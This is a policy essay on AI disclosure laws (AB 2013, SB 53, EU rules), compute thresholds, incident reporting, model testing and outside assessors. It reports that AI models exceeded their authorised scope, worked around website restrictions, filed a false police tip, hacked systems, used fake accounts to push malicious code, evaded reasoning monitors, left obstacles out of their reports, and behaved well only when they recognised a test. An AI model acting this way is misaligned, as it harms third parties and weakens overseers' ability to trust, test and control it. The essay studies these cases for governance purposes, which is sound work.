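Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, applies regardless of how much computation the developer used. Developers must disclose where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. In the EU, the Commission published a template for a similar summary in July 2025. Providers of general-purpose models had to start using it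 that August, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these laws may not give people the information they need, a problem it calls a "specification gap". A novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on one of her books, but a statement that the data include "copyrighted books" doesn't tell her. She would need to submit the title or some of the text and get a yes or no answer, and no current law requires developers to offer this. A researcher who wants to know whether the data represent the population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

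Even a precise statement about training data would be hard to check. A model can learn from a book and never reproduce it, so testing the model may not show that the book was used. A model can also produce a passage word for word without having been trained on it. An investigator would often need access to the training data.

The incentives to disclose are also weak in California. AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the Attorney General to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Individuals can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect the penalties. A developer that admits to using copyrighted work, however, may face a lawsuit that costs much more than the penalties. Employers in New York City have a similar reason not to publish a bad bias audit.

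Shen and colleagues compare these laws to American nutrition labels, which helped inspire them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Some companies may also disclose too much. After a law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer could likewise name thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

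In January 2026, the month AB 2013 took effect, Shen and colleagues published this argument about how the laws are likely to work. It is more convincing about California than about the EU, which has a standard form, a responsible regulator and large fines. But the EU summary won't answer the novelist's question either. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing one clear purpose for each disclosure, standardising its format and designing it for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret it, since most consumers won't read it.

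### Which models SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the individual calculations a computer performs. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so SB 53 doesn't cover the model. If the developer adds another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The definition doesn't mention computation used to produce training data, or to train a larger model whose answers help train a smaller one, so a developer might argue that neither counts.

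In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which puts them below the threshold (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models seem to stay below the threshold even counting all the training that the law mentions.

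Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models. But nearly all the duties apply only to frontier models. SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a risk summary, apply its framework or report incidents for a model below the threshold. The Act doesn't cover a company that has never trained a model above the threshold, however capable its models are. Developers often publish safety information about smaller models voluntarily.

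Whistleblower protections are broader than the disclosure duties. They let certain employees of a frontier developer report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose "foundation models", however much computation it took to train them. The law could therefore protect an employee who reports a danger that the company had no duty to disclose.

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose computation, because developers can estimate it before training starts and it is easier to measure than danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, and combining it with other measures as technology changes. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.1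 × 10²⁵.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are covered. Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use, and according to McCandlish, people had generally overestimated Anthropic's total. Many observers may therefore have assumed that SB 53 applied to models that were exempt. Similarly, only the employer knows whether New York City's hiring law covers its software.

The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations, and its Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

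But a lower threshold will eventually cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Any fixed threshold will need regular updates. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

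Kaplan argues against relying on any single measure. He was discussing proposals to slow AI development by limiting how well a model can predict text before reinforcement learning, but disclosure rules have the same problem. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on that measure but 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan would also test the finished model and look at how much AI contributes to building new systems. These tests measure the danger better than a computation count does, but a developer can't know the results before training the model.

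### The false police tip

Anthropic published a report in October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

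In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

None of the laws discussed here appears to have required Anthropic to report the tip. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines such incidents narrowly.

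| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the false tip qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, the case didn't involve the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
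| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not, since the tip was addressed to the police |

The incident must also involve a frontier model. Haiku 4.5 was very probably below that threshold, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The other cases in Anthropic's report probably didn't qualify either, because working around a website's restriction is different from deceiving Anthropic.

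The EU's definition is wider. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of incident. But a tip that ended up in a spam folder doesn't seem to fit any of these categories. New York's 72-hour deadline wasn't yet in force.

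The main problem was that Anthropic took so long to notice the incident, which a shorter deadline would not have solved. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later than one that monitors them well. Starting the period at the incident would be unfair to a company that couldn't have known about it. The alternative is to require adequate monitoring, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to incidents.

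A narrow definition can keep officials from overlooking a serious warning among thousands of trivial reports. But lawmakers also wanted to warn the government of emerging risks, and a definition mostly limited to deaths or enormous losses will often provide that warning too late. Small failures are more common and can show what might go wrong on a larger scale. The public learned about the police tip because Anthropic disclosed it, and a less forthcoming company could legally have kept a similar incident secret.

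### The investigation of OpenAI

SB 53 also failed to cover a hack by OpenAI's technology earlier in 2026, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The hack involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. McCandlish blames the 10²⁶ threshold, but lowering it would not have been enough, because the hack would still have counted as a critical safety incident only if it caused injury or enormous damage, or if the model had dangerously deceived OpenAI.

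California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. If SB 53 doesn't cover the hack, the state will probably have to rely on a different law or find that OpenAI broke another duty, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

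This shows that a state can act without a report under SB 53, at least when an incident becomes public and has an identifiable victim. The state is less likely to hear about incidents that stay inside a company. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so officials depend mainly on developers' reports, complaints from the public and whistleblowers.

### The case for starting with disclosure

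Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to learn what stricter rules should require, and don't claim that publishing documents makes AI safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma because companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly treats disclosure as groundwork for later policy.

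Disclosure was a good place to begin because in 2025 nobody knew enough to write a detailed safety standard for every frontier model, and a poor one could have become obsolete within months. Public frameworks also let outsiders find problems, as Zhu's study shows. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law isn't the reason those frameworks exist. But it can stop a large developer from withdrawing its framework when keeping its promises becomes expensive.

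It is also too early to judge the results. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027.

However, people can learn from disclosure only if developers must disclose the right things. If California's first report contains no incidents, readers won't know whether frontier models behaved well or whether their failures didn't meet the definition. Waiting another year won't fix that, but changing the definitions could. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have already announced a bill to strengthen the state's AI rules and slow down development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

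## Safety testing and outside assessment of frontier AI models

SB 53 lets large developers choose the tests behind their published risk summaries. Poor results can lead a developer to shelve a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Good results are harder to interpret, because some models show signs of recognising a test and may behave differently in use. Outside assessors can look beyond the scores, but developers invite them and largely set the terms of their work.

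### What a pre-release evaluation measures

Developers usually report safety test results in a system card, which they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether users can trick it into answering them, whether it obeys restrictions, and whether it deceives users when one of its tools is broken. Developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and check the filters they put around a model to block harmful answers.

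Outside testers sometimes find problems in time for the developer to fix them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variants with normal filters had refused from the start, so the fix added a second layer of protection.

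A test of dangerous abilities can also be too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR (2026) concluded that the tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on limited information from Anthropic.

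After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A model that passes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. That distinction matters because a model may do well on a test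 that resembles its training and badly on one that doesn't.

### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. A model is evaluation-aware when it shows signs of knowing it is being tested, for instance by remarking in its written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

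The new model also failed more often to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, when it described its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. If it recognised half the tests, they would see 0.5%. Two models with the same score can therefore behave very differently in use, and the one that recognises more tests may be worse.

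Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a model that is more aware of being tested mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible but not certain. A model can notice a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, and the number of visible signs of awareness also depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down.

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to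 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same good results.

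Models can also mistake reality for a test. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model therefore needs to behave well even when it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

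A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is like a car with a defeat device, which passes its emissions test and then pollutes more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to recognise the test cycle, but a model could develop this behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers reward good behaviour during training, and a model may learn to behave well only in situations that look like training.

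This makes the American rules on defeat devices hard to copy, because an AI developer can't disclose something it didn't write and may be unable to find. Europe's road test is a better precedent, because it made testing harder to distinguish from ordinary driving. The GPT-6 Astra card includes something similar, a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating how OpenAI's own staff use Codex. The simulations should look much more like real work than an invented scenario, but they can't represent uses the staff have never tried.

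### Can behavioural tests verify safety?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot answer some safety questions. By observing what a model does, testers can show that it has a dangerous ability or measure its bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout the test produces the same results as a model without one.

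Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. For each, they compared the access needed to check the required safety claims with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They call the shortfall an "audit gap" and found one to some degree in all seven of their main cases. They put SB 53 in the worst category, where evaluators would need a kind of access that nobody yet provides at scale.

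Their logic is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly. For any other model, the value of a test depends on q, the probability that a model with a hidden objective would pass. Suppose testers initially see a 10% chance that a model has one, and that a model without one always passes. After a pass, the chance is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

| Probability that a model with a hidden objective passes (q) | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
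|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

A test is therefore quite informative if models struggle to hide bad behaviour, but worthless if they can hide it easily. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved openly in nine of 43 runs, so at least some bad behaviour still shows up in tests. But the chance that a model hides bad behaviour probably rises as models get better at recognising tests, and testers can't measure that chance by counting the failures they catch, because the count leaves out every model that hides successfully. "Cannot verify" is therefore a fair description, but it doesn't mean that tests provide no evidence.

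The argument about governance is weaker. SB 53 does not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law even if no one can verify its claims. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text. They write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier California bill, but the law has penalties of its own. Still, officials and the public may assume that a published safety assessment establishes more than the law requires it to.

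Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that developers could also train a model to avoid triggering the probe.

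They therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. An outside evaluator would try to reproduce the developer's results in a secure computing environment, judge them against thresholds set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet in full for the largest ones.

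If such methods fail, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose much the same for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Under their proposal, researchers who can't share their evidence even with confidential reviewers could still describe it, but couldn't use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release.

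### The model OpenAI didn't release

A bad test result can lead a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

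Here the test worked as a precondition for release, even though no regulator had to approve the model. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have waived the result. Its decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a release for safety, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money or about to lose its lead.

Repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. If a test wrongly passes unsafe models 20% of the time and a developer submits five unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the results are independent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. There is no evidence that it simply revised a model until the scores improved, but a regulator relying on such tests would want to know how many versions had failed.

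A release test also can't prevent harm from a model that the developer uses only internally. A model withheld from release may still write code or run experiments inside the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

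In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

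The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion, and someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic wouldn't learn it. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance won't hold as models improve, while good safeguards might last longer.

In reviewing the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models that automate research was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). For the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

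### Terms for outside assessors

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Assessors have since gained more access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains the terms for the team's six members. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

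| Arrangement | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | More limited rights to publish |
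| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

How evaluators are paid is the least settled part of these arrangements. Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace, and wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Who pays assessors can affect what they report. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported more accurately in an experiment where factories no longer chose or paid them.

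Giving outside assessors more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much deeper access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers had to trust its judgment of evidence they couldn't see.

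*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve the trust placed in it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Outside scrutiny has also helped uncover an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached real systems during hacking tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that had been left out of the scan, which led it to a fourth case.

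The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public that a safety argument is weak, and a company may improve its argument or its safeguards to avoid embarrassment, but METR can't stop the company from using or releasing the model.

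### The White House Accord

AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The commitments are voluntary, so the Accord isn't strictly a mandate.

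On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, and Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, so Nvidia and SpaceX may have to change the most to meet the first deadline.

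The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but has no common standard for judging whether they are adequate. New York City's bias audits, which have no passing score, share this weakness. With standards, auditors could compare companies and identify missing controls. But a company can have every required control and still have a model whose good test results don't carry over to real use, which is the problem Seth and Sankarapu describe.

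A voluntary agreement can still produce compliance if someone powerful is watching, as with Australia's reviews of regulations. The White House could similarly press six named companies to keep their promises. This pressure should work best for duties that officials can easily check, such as hiring an auditor by the end of the year. Officials will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access, expertise and independence to find a serious problem.

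## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight mandates did best when someone checked something close to the aim, the result had consequences, and the regulated party could deliver what the aim required. Wherever a mandate fell short, at least one of these conditions was missing, though no single cause explains all eight cases.

| Case | What was counted | Who checked, and when | Sanction | Who paid | Aim met | Aim missed |
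|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex in biomedical research | Whether a study would use both sexes | NIH reviewers, before funding | A worse score | Researchers, from their grants | More studies include females | Comparing the sexes |
| Clinical trial reporting | Registration and posted results | Journals, before publication; FDA, occasionally, after the deadline | Rejection by journals; fines that FDA has never imposed | Sponsors | A public record of which trials exist | Complete results on time |
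| NOx from diesel cars | Exhaust in the laboratory, and since 2017 on the road | Approval authorities, before sale; since 2019 also in use | No approval; fines and recalls | Carmakers and buyers | Cleaner new cars since 2017 | Cleaner cars before 2017 |
| CO2 from cars | Laboratory CO2, averaged over all new cars | Regulators, each year | €95 per gram over target, per car | Carmakers; drivers, through fuel | More battery-electric cars | More efficient engines on the road |
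| Conflict minerals | Whether companies investigated and reported | SEC, after filing | Enforcement action, relaxed in 2017 | Companies; Congolese miners | Companies examine their suppliers | Less violence |
| Hiring software in New York | Impact ratios in a published audit | City officials, mostly after complaints | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Employers | A few public audits | Informing applicants; the effect on discrimination is unknown |
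| AI disclosure laws | Published frameworks, summaries and incident reports | State or EU officials, after publication | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of turnover in the EU | Developers | Public safety plans that are harder to withdraw | Early warning of incidents, so far |
| Frontier model testing | Behaviour in tests | Developers, before release; assessors they invite | The developer may withhold the model | Developers, mostly | Finding some faults before release | Showing how a model will behave in use |

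The last two rows are provisional, since the AI laws are new and much of the testing is voluntary.

Cost doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Full exhaust equipment for a diesel car cost well over €1,000, yet carmakers made it work once they had to pass a road test. Posting a summary of a trial's results costs far less than running the trial, but sponsors often don't do it.

### Measurement without consequences

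The CO2 rules fell short even though their aim could be measured. Fuel meters have recorded what millions of European cars burn, and Díaz and colleagues still found emissions far above the official figures. The search for hidden objectives in AI models fits the more expected pattern, in which a mandate fails because nobody can measure its aim.

An experiment in Surat, in the Indian state of Gujarat, shows what meters can miss. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state's pollution regulator made 318 coal-burning plants install instruments that continuously measure the particles leaving their chimneys. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of the plants to an emissions market. Each needed permits for all the particles its instrument recorded, could trade permits with the others, and paid a fine if it ended the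 period with too few.

The other 156 plants had the same instruments but stayed under the old rules, which relied on occasional visits. Officials could use the continuous readings to decide which plants to look at, but not as legal grounds for a penalty. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the old rules. The market plants also held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had met the old standard before the experiment.

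The two compliance rates refer to different rules, so they aren't directly comparable. The regulator also tightened the market's overall limit during the experiment, which explains some of the fall in emissions. But both groups had meters, so metering alone can't explain the difference between them. Europe's fuel meters resemble those in the second group because their readings don't count toward a carmaker's target.

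### Penalties that nobody imposes

*The TrialsTracker*, which introduced a tool for monitoring unreported trials, put compliance with the 2007 law on reporting trial results at about one in five and noted that FDA had never used its power to fine sponsors for reporting late. By 2019, sponsors were reporting about 41% of trials on time, although FDA still hadn't imposed a fine. The two figures come from different methods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Campaigners had also begun to publicise missing results, and in 2017 the government had clarified which trials the law covered. That clarification may have done more to improve reporting than the unused penalty.

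Sponsors comply much more reliably when they want something from FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind newly approved uses of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval, but for only 10 of the 101 trials that it didn't cover. These sponsors aren't typical, because a company with a newly approved drug has less reason to hide its results than one whose drug failed. Still, they faced the same fines as other sponsors and also had to certify to FDA that they had complied.

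Penalties that regulators do impose can also fail to deter companies that don't expect to be caught. The record 1998 settlement with truck engine makers didn't stop Volkswagen from installing defeat devices a decade later.

### Missing duties and unreachable aims

Some mandates never clearly required what their makers hoped for. NIH wanted researchers to learn how the sexes differ, but its firmest demand was that they justify leaving one out. In eight of the nine fields that Woitowich and colleagues compared, the share of studies using both sexes rose, but the share that analysed data by sex didn't change.

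Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. *Navigating the paradigm shift of sex inclusive preclinical research and lessons learnt* calls the movement "a success story" because far more published work now includes both sexes. That is fair as a judgment of inclusion, and the article acknowledges that much remains to be done before research gets the full benefit.

The conflict minerals law had a different problem. Most companies carried out the investigations it required, but a phone manufacturer can't end the conflict in eastern Congo. It can only change what it buys, and the easiest change was to stop buying Congolese minerals.

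This difference affects how much revising a rule can help. NIH could ask for a comparison of the sexes, or a reason for not making one. California could widen its definition of an AI safety incident. But rewriting the questionnaire that companies send their suppliers wouldn't give the companies control over armed groups. Plug-in hybrids fall in between, because carmakers can't make drivers charge their cars but can design cars that encourage it.

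### What changed for NOx

Europe's NOx rules are the clearest example among the eight cases of a mandate that was repaired. The laboratory limit stayed the same, and carmakers already had the technology to meet it. But from 2017, a new model also had to pass an emissions test on public roads before it could go on sale, and its software couldn't recognise the trip as a test.

Later checks on cars in use, and the European Commission's power to test cars and impose fines, meant that carmakers could no longer rely on a lenient national authority. The roadside measurements can't show how much each change contributed to the fall in NOx.

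The repair worked partly because carmakers already controlled how their engines treat exhaust, so they could meet the test's requirements.

In 2017 the ICCT called for the EU to introduce road tests for CO2 and a "not-to-exceed limit" on the gap between real and official emissions, "as it already exists for air pollutant emissions" (CleanTechnica, *ICCT*, 2017). The EU chose to collect data on the gap first and decide later how to use it.

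The ICCT also pointed to the United States, where independent on-road testing had long been routine and the fuel consumption gap had grown much less. But those tests didn't expose Volkswagen's NOx emissions, since on-road testing helps only with the pollutants it measures.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Several of these mandates depend on an outside auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays. The best evidence that this arrangement is a problem also comes from Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution, and each plant hired its own auditor.

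Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, too little to cover proper measurements at most plants.
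- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at plants under the old system and found that the audits there were close to worthless. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of readings were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

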